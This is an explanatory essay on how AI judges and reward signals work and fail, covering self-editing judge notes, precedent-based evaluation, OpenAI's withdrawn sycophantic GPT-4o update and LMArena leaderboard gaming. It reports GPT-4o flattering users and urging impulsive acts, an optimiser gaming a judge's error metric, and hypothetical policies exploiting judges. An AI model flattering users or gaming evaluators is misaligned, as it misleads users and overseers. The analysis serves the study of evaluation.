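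Now suppose the Eiffel Tower case comes first. The judge chooses "Paris" and notes that visible clues can justify a specific answer. When the tram case appears, the judge's criteria include looking for clues, so it finds the sign. It also reads the thermometer correctly, and so makes no errors in this order, compared with three in the other.

Swapping the answers wouldn't reveal the errors, because the judge would choose the vague answer in either position. The bad note would do less damage in the selective version. There, the fixed prompt would choose "Paris" both times, and that verdict would stand. The note could affect only the cases where the fixed prompt's verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

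### Consistent but wrong

This protection also prevents selective learning from correcting errors that the unchanging judge makes in both orders. There were 340 such errors on the first benchmark, about a third of the consistent verdicts, and 117 on the second. Even with perfect verdicts on all the other cases, selective learning would have reached only 72.7% accuracy on the first benchmark, less than the 74.5% that full learning reached. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't identify these errors without the correct answers.

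*Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that repeating the same test doesn't show whether a judge's verdicts reflect quality, since a judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal that bias, but not a steady preference for long answers or a false belief about the subject. The judge's notes are unlikely to fill these coverage gaps if its review of its own verdicts misses the same problems. The judge also only compares answers, so it picks a winner even when both are bad.

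### What longer runs might do

Jwa and colleagues tested the judge only on existing answers. They didn't train a policy against it, and no interested party chose the cases. In training, the judge would take its notes on the policy's answers. It might learn to reject a trick that a frozen judge would keep rewarding, or it might record the trick as a sign of quality. Developers would also have to keep the notes unchanged while the judge worked through a group of answers, or it would compare them by different standards.

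Very long runs are also untested. On the first benchmark, full learning involved 312 rewrites and selective learning only 62. Selective learning's cumulative accuracy stayed above the unchanging judge's, but a cumulative average is slow to show a recent decline. Rescoring a set of old examples at regular intervals, as Li proposes, would be a better test.

The closest evidence comes from AI agents that keep notes on their own attempts at multi-step tasks. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol through hundreds of coding tasks and periodically retested it on the first 50 and on 50 it had never seen. Two existing memory methods helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory on both sets. Song and colleagues suggest that new notes may have crowded out useful old ones, and that the agents may have judged their own flawed attempts too generously.

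Rewriting existing notes, as the note-taking judge does, was especially harmful in their tests on web tasks. An agent without memory succeeded 64.20% of the time. Adding new notes without changing old ones raised the success rate to 70.10%, while repeatedly editing and merging notes lowered it to 54.57%. This drop occurred even though the system that wrote the notes had access to official results and reference answers, which Jwa and colleagues' judge does not.

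Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe one way errors survive, which they call error reproduction. A wrong rule shapes what the agent does, the agent records what it did, and it later infers the same rule from that record, which remains even if the original rule is deleted. In four comparisons, agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it scored 3.3 to 28 points higher than agents that kept it. Both kinds of agent kept the records of past tasks, so the harm came from keeping the guidance.

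Two other studies found losses that measuring success on new tasks would miss. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) measured an average loss of 2.3% on old tasks after ordinary memory updates, and 0.7% when the system protected memories with a good record. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that attacks on agents succeeded more often as the agents stored experience, even though all of it came from harmless tasks. Safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

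These results may not carry over fully to judges, because an agent's mistake can derail all the steps that follow, while a judge starts each case with a fresh pair of answers. Learning from one's own output can work. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) retrained a judge of images and text over four rounds on data it had generated. Its scores rose by 10% on average in the first round and by about 3% in each later round. Song and colleagues' own system, which compares eight attempts at each task before writing a note, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 88.5% without seeing the correct answers. It also kept its advantage in the long run, so decline isn't inevitable.

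A sensible precaution is to test a lesson before keeping it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that lessons often help with similar cases but do harm in cases that only look similar, and that broad lessons do the most harm. Their system applies each lesson temporarily and keeps it only if

$$G \ge \eta, \qquad P_{\text{fail}} \le \delta, \qquad D \le \beta$$

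where $G$ is the average gain on cases the lesson should help with, $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the failure rate on cases chosen to mislead it, and $D$ is the average damage on cases the agent already handled well. The other three symbols are limits set in advance. In the constructed example, the Eiffel Tower would be a good case for the second test, and the lesson about place names would probably fail it.

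The test requires cases with checkable results, so a judge of photographs or essays would need someone to supply trusted verdicts. Even trusted verdicts may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. The program once deleted the whole rubric, after which the judge's replies became unreadable and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because the judge's earlier 4s and 5s were further from the human average than a constant 3.

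## Judging by precedent with case-based reasoning

A judge that condenses its experience into general instructions can lose the details of the cases behind them. It can instead keep the cases and look up the relevant ones for each new verdict, as English and American courts do with earlier decisions. AI researchers call this *case-based reasoning*. The first such system, built at Yale in the early 1980s, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

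### From remembered cases to verdicts

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one example, a doctor retrieves from memory the case of a patient who had similar symptoms two weeks earlier, and reuses its diagnosis and treatment. If the treatment fails, the doctor revises it, then retains the result as a new case. General knowledge can help at every step. For instance, the doctor knows to compare patients' symptoms and not their hair colour.

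We can turn this cycle into an evaluator by treating a new piece of work as the problem and its verdict as the solution. The evaluator retrieves similar work that somebody has already judged, reuses those verdicts, and stores the result for next time.

Revision is the hardest step of case-based reasoning to apply to evaluation. A doctor who reuses a treatment from an earlier case can see that it failed when the patient stays ill, but when an evaluator reuses a verdict that turns out to be wrong, often nothing happens to reveal the error. The evaluator therefore needs an expert or some later outcome to show which verdicts were mistakes. Without either, it stores unchecked verdicts, as does the judge that takes notes on its own work.

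### How the measure of likeness can decide the verdict

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent exactly how much paracetamol to give a child, and the evaluator has three decided cases. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, describe a common way to compare them. The evaluator rates the similarity of each attribute from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

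$$\text{sim}(x,c)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,c)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $x$ is the new answer, $c$ is a stored case, $s_i$ is their similarity on attribute $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. The table uses invented similarities for three attributes and shows the averages under three sets of weights.

| Stored case | Verdict | Patient | Drug | Form of advice | Equal weights | Patient counts double | Form ignored |
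|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dose of paracetamol for an adult | Accept | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| General advice on a child's fever, with no dose | Accept | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | **0.75** |
| Exact dose of a sedative for a child | Reject | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | **0.80** | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the closest case is the adult's dose of paracetamol, so the evaluator accepts the answer. If the patient counts double, the closest case is the sedative, and the evaluator rejects the answer. If the form of the advice doesn't count, the fever case is closest, and the evaluator accepts the answer again. A vote among all three cases would accept the answer whatever the weights.

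None of these calculations checks whether the dose is safe for the child, which is what the parent needs to know. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that several researchers have questioned whether the most similar case is the most useful. They describe a remedy from 1990, *validated retrieval*, which attaches a set of tests to each stored case. The evaluator uses the case only if the tests give the same results for the new problem. The adult's case might include a test of whether the dose is within the packet's range for that patient. This would prevent the worst mistakes, but somebody has to write the tests, and they are also a fixed list with gaps.

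Newer systems usually don't use separate attributes. A language model converts each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system retrieves the texts with the closest embeddings. This saves a lot of work, but the weights are hidden inside the model. Two answers about paracetamol for children could have very similar embeddings even if one recommends ten times the safe dose.

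The judged party can also exploit the evaluator's reliance on likeness. If the evaluator takes the patient's age from the answer, a chatbot could leave out the word "child" to make its answer more like the accepted adult case. The answer might then get a better verdict without being any safer.

### When a past decision binds a new one

The philosopher John Horty's *reason model*, a formal account of legal precedent, defines when a past decision binds an evaluator. Similarity can't settle this because it is a matter of degree. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives a compact version of the model, which describes each case by its *factors*, facts that favour one side or the other. A precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and a reason, which is a set of factors favouring the winning side that the judge considered sufficient for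 that outcome.

Each decision therefore sets a priority: its reason outweighs all the opposing factors in that case. If $X$ is the reason and $L$ is the set of factors present on the losing side, then for any factors $V$ on the winning side and $U$ on the losing side,

$$V \text{ outweighs } U \quad\text{if}\quad X\subseteq V \;\text{ and }\; U\subseteq L$$

The first condition means that $V$ contains the whole reason, and the second means that the judge had already found everything in $U$ too weak. A set of precedents is consistent if no two of its priorities contradict each other. A judge may decide a new case either way as long as the set stays consistent.

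Suppose citing an official leaflet and explaining when to see a doctor are factors in favour of accepting a medical answer, while stating an exact dose and the patient being a child are factors against. The first answer cites the leaflet, explains when to see a doctor and states an exact dose for an adult. The judge accepts it because it cites the leaflet. In later cases, citing the leaflet outweighs stating an exact dose, so the judge must also accept an answer that cites the leaflet and states an exact dose for an adult but doesn't explain when to see a doctor.

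The next answer cites the leaflet and states a dose for a child. The precedent doesn't cover children, so the judge may accept or reject the answer, but may not reject it merely because it states a dose, since that would contradict the first decision. If the judge rejects it because the patient is a child, this sets a new priority, and the judge must then reject any answer about a child that has only the leaflet in its favour. If a later answer also explains when to see a doctor, the judge may again accept or reject it.

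Horty's *result model* narrows precedents by treating all the factors on the winning side as the reason for the decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a precedent then binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side. The first decision would no longer settle how to judge the second answer, because that answer lacks the advice about seeing a doctor.

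Consistency guarantees that an answer can't fail if it has every factor that justified an earlier acceptance and no opposing factor that was absent from the earlier case. This helps protect against arbitrary verdicts, but each precedent covers few cases. With five possible factors on each side, there are 1,024 combinations. If an answer was accepted because of two factors, despite three opposing ones, that precedent covers new cases with both of those two factors, any or none of the other three favourable factors, and no opposing factors beyond the original three. That makes 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, or about 6%.

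Consistency also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since a judge could consistently accept dangerous doses from official-looking sources. As with rubrics, the list of factors can omit something important, such as the size of the dose, and an AI judge can misread which factors are present.

### Precedents against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether precedents lead to better verdicts than written rules do. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 as one of two groups of people would. Both groups had seen toxic posts, but only one consisted of people who had been targets themselves.

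For each new case, their system retrieves the 15 past cases with the closest embeddings. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as irrelevant. The most common verdict among the precedents becomes the new verdict, and the closest case breaks any tie. In the comparison, people or the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the written guidelines and decided for themselves. These are the gains in accuracy from using precedents, in percentage points:

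| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Comments on video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Comments on personal disputes | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

All the gains were statistically significant except the two for personal disputes. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because the moderators tended to be lenient in ambiguous cases.

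These are large gains, but a verdict counted as correct if it matched the moderators' decision or the group's average rating of the post. The precedents came from the same records, so they contained information that the guidelines lacked, such as how harshly a group uses a five-point scale. This helps if the aim is to follow a community's standards, but it doesn't show that the standards are good. The human test was also small, and its coronavirus result was based on only ten comments. Because Chen and Zhang shuffled the cases, some precedents may have been newer than the comments they helped to judge, so the results provide little evidence about how quickly precedents become outdated.

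After the human participants had read the past cases, Chen and Zhang also asked them for their own verdicts. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than rule-based ones. In the fifth, they were 20 points better. Examples alone often weren't enough, so part of the benefit of binding precedents may come from the vote, which averages several past decisions and reduces the influence of one person's habits.

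### Building a store of cases

Reddit's moderators had already made thousands of decisions, but a new AI system has no such record. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to create one, using legal advice as their example. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and discussed them with 20 legal experts. In one question, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. The experts identified details that would affect what an AI system should say, such as whether children play the games and whether advertisers also collect data.

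GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one detail at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public rate five kinds of response, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, by how appropriate and harmful each would be. An AI system can then use the finished cases as precedents.

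This adds cases similar to each question, but the number of possible cases grows quickly. With five details and three versions of each, changing one detail at a time gives 15 variations per question, or 495 in total. Covering every combination would take 243 per question, or about 8,000 in total. Another limitation is that the ratings concern the kind of response, so a precedent might establish that a specific answer is appropriate without helping anyone judge whether its legal content is correct.

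Feng and colleagues describe a process but did not test whether it improves an AI system's behaviour. The argument for the process is partly political. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, explains that people may agree about particular cases even when they can't agree on general principles. A store of cases could therefore represent a wider range of views than a list of principles written by an AI company. That seems plausible, but somebody still has to choose the cases and decide whose ratings count.

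### MemAlign's guidelines and examples

A judge can also use precedents and general guidelines together. *MemAlign*, a system from the data and AI software company Databricks, builds both from experts' comments. In one example, a chatbot answers a customer who complains about being charged twice, correctly explaining the error and saying when the refund will arrive. An ordinary AI judge approves the reply, but an expert objects that it is too cold and should start with reassurance. MemAlign extracts a guideline from comments like this and stores difficult cases as examples. For each new verdict, the judge receives all the guidelines and the most relevant examples (five in the company's tests).

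Databricks compared MemAlign with programs that improve a judge by rewriting its prompt. On ten datasets, MemAlign learned from up to 50 examples in 40 seconds for about $0.03, while the other programs took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. Each later verdict takes up to a second longer because MemAlign has to search its memory. All the published results come from Databricks.

The differences in accuracy were less striking. On examples the judge had already learned from, MemAlign often exceeded 90%, while the other methods tended to level off between 70% and 90%. This mainly shows that new lessons don't erase old ones, since a judge that can look up the expert's verdict on the same example ought to do well. On new examples, MemAlign did better at judging whether answers were correct and roughly tied with the other methods on the other four kinds of judgement. Its main advantages are therefore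 speed and cost, which matter because they let an expert correct the judge and see the effect almost at once.

In a test on one dataset, both parts of the memory helped. After 50 examples, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, caught up with much stronger models such as GPT-5.2. When a verdict depends on a company's own standards, a few dozen corrections may help more than switching to a better model.

Adding a guideline to memory can cause more drift than adding an example. A new example influences only the verdicts for which the system retrieves it, so most other verdicts stay the same, but a new guideline goes into every prompt and could change any verdict. If an expert's complaint about one cold reply becomes a rule that every reply must begin with an apology, the judge may start to reject good answers to simple questions.

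Neither Databricks nor Chen and Zhang trained a policy against their judge, so their results don't show how well precedents hold up under strong optimisation pressure.

### Missing cases and copied mistakes

An evaluator that relies on similarity can always find a nearest case, even if nothing in its store is relevant. In Chen and Zhang's system, if the judge marks all 15 retrieved cases as irrelevant, the closest one decides the verdict anyway. The user sees an ordinary verdict with no sign that it lacks support. Setting a minimum similarity would help. So would telling users whether an answer comes from a stored solution or is new, as *Levels of AI Memory* (Floyd, Leake and colleagues, 2025) suggests for AI systems. An evaluator could also send cases without a precedent to an expert. Feng and colleagues expect that some new questions will have no close match and will need to become cases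 themselves.

Retrieved cases can also cause errors. In *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, Yin and Leake (2026) had six language models answer exam questions. With each question, the model was given the most similar earlier question, its own answer to it, and whether that answer was right. Accuracy rose in 14 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although only four of the gains were statistically significant. In another version, models got a second try at questions they had missed. One model then correctly answered 23 history questions that it had got wrong without stored cases, but it also missed 12 that it had got right without them. These models were solving problems rather than judging work, and an answer key gave them reliable feedback. A judge that stores its own unchecked verdicts would probably do worse.

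Such a judge can keep repeating its early mistakes. Suppose it sees 100 kinds of answer, with 50 examples of each. It gets the first verdict of each kind wrong 10% of the time, and every later verdict copies the nearest case. On average, ten kinds of answer will get 50 wrong verdicts each. A judge that decided every case separately with the same error rate would also make about 500 errors, but they would be spread across all the kinds, at about five each. The copied errors are harder to notice because the verdicts for each kind are consistent. They would also be easier for a policy to exploit, since the same kind of bad answer would pass every time.

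Legal rules about consistency don't solve this. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) proposes that a court can discard a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. This works if the higher court was right. In a store where all verdicts have equal standing, a similar rule would keep a mistaken early verdict and discard a correct later one that contradicted it. The store therefore needs to give some verdicts, such as those of experts, more authority than others, and to let the experts overrule old cases.

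Keeping both verdicts also causes trouble. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which two contradictory precedents require a third case to be decided for both the plaintiff and the defendant. Newer versions of Horty's model can work with inconsistent precedents. Chen and Zhang's majority vote avoids the problem in practice, but it can let several copies of a mistake outvote a single correct decision.

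### Which cases an evaluator can forget

Adding cases to the store eventually brings diminishing returns. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues explain that new cases increasingly overlap with old ones, while each addition slows the search. Search time matters less with modern software, but space in the judge's prompt is still limited. If an evaluator retrieves five nearly identical cases, they may crowd out a different case that would have changed the verdict.

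Deleting cases at random, or deleting those that the system seldom uses, is risky because some rare cases are irreplaceable. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, worked out how to identify them. For each case $c$ in a store $C$, they define two sets:

$$\text{Coverage}(c)=\{c'\in C: c \text{ can solve } c'\},\qquad \text{Reachable}(c)=\{c'\in C: c' \text{ can solve } c\}$$

For an evaluator, one case "solves" another if its verdict would also be right for the other. A case is *pivotal* if no other case can solve it, so deleting it leaves a gap. An *auxiliary* case is safe to delete because another case covers everything it does and more. *Support* cases come in groups with the same coverage, so keeping one from each group is enough. *Spanning* cases connect areas that other cases already cover, so they matter only if those other cases are deleted. Smyth and Keane's method deletes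 auxiliary cases first, then support, then spanning, and pivotal cases last.

Smyth and Keane tested their method on a system that estimates property values. Its store began with 50 cases, which together could solve all 160 test problems, and could grow to 75. After that, the system had to delete an old case to make room for each new one. With random deletion, it could eventually solve only 86% of the test problems. With a standard rule that favoured the cases that saved the most time, the figure was 80%. With Smyth and Keane's method, it stayed at 100%. To solve all the test problems, 27 of the original 50 cases would have been enough: 20 pivotal cases and one from each of seven support groups.

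The method relies on future problems resembling the stored cases. That may be reasonable for property values, but a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers. A case that looks redundant now could later be the only useful precedent for one of them.

*Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* found that Smyth and Keane's method is also sensitive to noisy cases. In a store of verdicts, this could happen because a wrong verdict usually disagrees with its neighbours. No neighbour can "solve" it, so the method treats it as pivotal and keeps it. Other methods, which Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues trace back to 1972, try to remove noise instead. But deleting every case that disagrees with its neighbours would also remove genuine exceptions, such as the one drug that is safe for adults but dangerous for children. An exception and an error can look the same from the pattern of verdicts alone,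 so an expert has to read the case.

### Tracing and removing a bad precedent

An expert can read the record behind a verdict in Chen and Zhang's system. The verdict follows from a simple count over a list of named cases, so a user who disagrees can check each one. If two judges reach different verdicts, comparing the precedents they chose may show why. By contrast, if a reward model gives an answer 6 points, nobody can easily identify the training examples responsible. Chen and Zhang's record would be more useful if it included reasons, as Horty's model requires, but they left these out to save work.

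MemAlign offers a weaker kind of explanation. Its judge receives guidelines and retrieved examples but does not have to follow them. The list of examples shows what the judge received, but not which example, if any, changed its verdict. To find out, a developer would have to remove one example at a time and rerun the judge.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in a case-based judge than in a trained one. Databricks lets users delete or overwrite old records when experts change their minds or requirements change, and the memory then updates automatically. Removing the influence of a bad judgement from a reward model generally means retraining it.

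Deleting a bad precedent works best when all the verdicts come from people. If a judge has stored 49 of its own later verdicts that copied the precedent, those copies will keep causing the same mistake after the original is gone. A system that records which precedents supported each verdict can find those 49 cases and send them back for review.

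## User ratings as the evaluator, in GPT-4o's withdrawn update and LMArena

An expert can read through a store of precedents and delete a bad one, but that isn't practical when the evaluator works from the combined ratings of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. User votes also decide the rankings on LMArena, a website that compares anonymous answers from different models, and AI companies have found ways to influence those rankings.

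### How a new reward weakened an old one

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April version of GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

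An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$, the total is

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\cdot\text{primary} + w\cdot\text{ratings}$$

With $w=0.2$, the frank answer wins 0.76 to 0.66, but with $w=0.5$, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.70. The scores are equal at $w=0.4$, and above that, training makes flattery more likely.

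OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish the real weights or an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI put more of the blame on ratings, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

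The ratings may have accurately reflected what users liked. If so, the problem was the preferences themselves rather than reward-model overoptimisation, because people rate an answer soon after reading it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may not discover the mistake until after they have lost their money.

### What the checks before release found

OpenAI reviewed new versions in four ways. Offline tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat quality and personality. Expert testers talked to the model at length. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked for harm that a malicious user might cause. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

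The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could not work as a reference evaluator because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers were the only independent check that caught the problem, and they had no score to compare with the users' approval.

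*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and picked a handful for the A/B test. Users preferred the version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. According to three employees, that team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.

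OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. This and the employees' account could both be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal review, but the warning the employees describe seems much more specific than "slightly off".

A fixed test for flattery could have blocked the release at the safety stage, before the A/B test. For example, it might have given the model 100 weak business plans and failed it for praising more than five. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, but its release process had no such test. The gap was foreseeable, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

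Adding the flattery test to the offline set might not have been enough. At the time, OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, so it could have released the update despite a poor result on flattery because users liked it, just as it did despite the experts' doubts. A failing result needed to block the release, and the pass mark needed to be fixed, because requiring only that each version be no worse than the last would have allowed whatever flattery was already there.

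### The withdrawal and what followed

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained about the model's flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

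OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and that the company didn't restore an even earlier version because it wanted to keep recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Chief executive Sam Altman publicly acknowledged that more than one recent update had made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that behavioural problems, including those of deception and personality, could block a release based on expert judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

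Long-term satisfaction should be a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied with something that is bad for them. Before the April update, OpenAI and researchers at MIT had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, but it makes daily return visits a doubtful measure of benefit.

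Later models flattered users less, which made them somewhat less popular. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A fixed test that scores one answer at a time would also miss those patterns.

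Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and circulated goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Sycophancy tests may keep user ratings from dominating training, but OpenAI still has a commercial reason to please users.

### How votes become ratings

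LMArena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes collected.

The site converts these votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A, ignoring ties, is

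$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316. A should therefore win 1/1.316, or about 76%, of the votes. A 10-point lead gives only 51.4%, so models several places apart in the ranking can be almost equally popular.

The first version of the site used the Elo system, which adjusts both ratings after every contest. Elo gives recent games more weight because it assumes that players improve or decline, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. A released model usually stays the same, so Arena now fits the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to train reward models, to all the votes together. This method can rank two models that users have never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

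Arena can also extend the calculation to estimate how much a superficial feature affects votes, then remove that effect. When Arena did this for length and formatting in 2024, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. A later version also corrected for emojis and positive or negative sentiment. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to correct for two more biases in one group of votes. Voters had favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company that had supplied the earlier part of the conversation.

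These corrections work only for features that somebody has thought to measure. A short, plain answer with no emojis can still agree with a user's false belief.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. These are not the Singh and colleagues who studied how judges age. Most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, which they disclose.

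"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies were testing many unreleased models on LMArena under false names, then choosing which to publish. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. They identified the owners by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

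Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the models are identical. Each score is the true rating plus some luck, and the highest score usually has the most luck. If the luck has a standard deviation of $s$ points, the best of $N$ identical models will on average be too high by

$$b_N = m_N\, s,\qquad m_2\approx0.56,\quad m_{10}\approx1.54,\quad m_{50}\approx2.25$$

After 3,000 votes in fairly even contests, $s$ is about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 copies would then be about 14 points too high, equivalent to winning 52% of votes against an equal opponent.

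In its reply, Arena gives a similar estimate of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is far less than in the simulations by Singh and colleagues, who mention a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate of the gain from luck alone is more credible.

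The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one can gain from noise alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may also be noise, since their margins overlap too.

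Arena argues that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release. New votes remove the part due to luck, but not the part due to real differences between variants. If a company tests 27 versions and publishes the most popular, new votes should confirm that voters like it. Arena considers this a benefit because, in its view, the site has helped the company find its best model. Whether it is the best depends on why voters liked it. If they liked it mainly because it flattered them, the company has selected for flattery without training a model to flatter.

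### Unequal access to users' requests

Testing on Arena also gives companies data, because the site has to send each request to the models that answer it. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

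Arena objected to a similar figure of 8.8% and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%. Arena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of these models. That may be a good reason, but the companies already ahead still get the most data.

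To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Arena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the results on ArenaHard, so they don't establish a gain on the live site. Training on real users' requests could also make a model better at answering them without improving its score on multiple-choice questions. The experiment is good evidence that the data is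 valuable, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from matching the judge's preferences.

### Ratings that change or stop changing

Because votes keep arriving, what a rating measures can change even when the model stays the same. Singh and colleagues report that requests in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This shift would have raised the rating of a model that is strong in Russian, even if the model hadn't improved.

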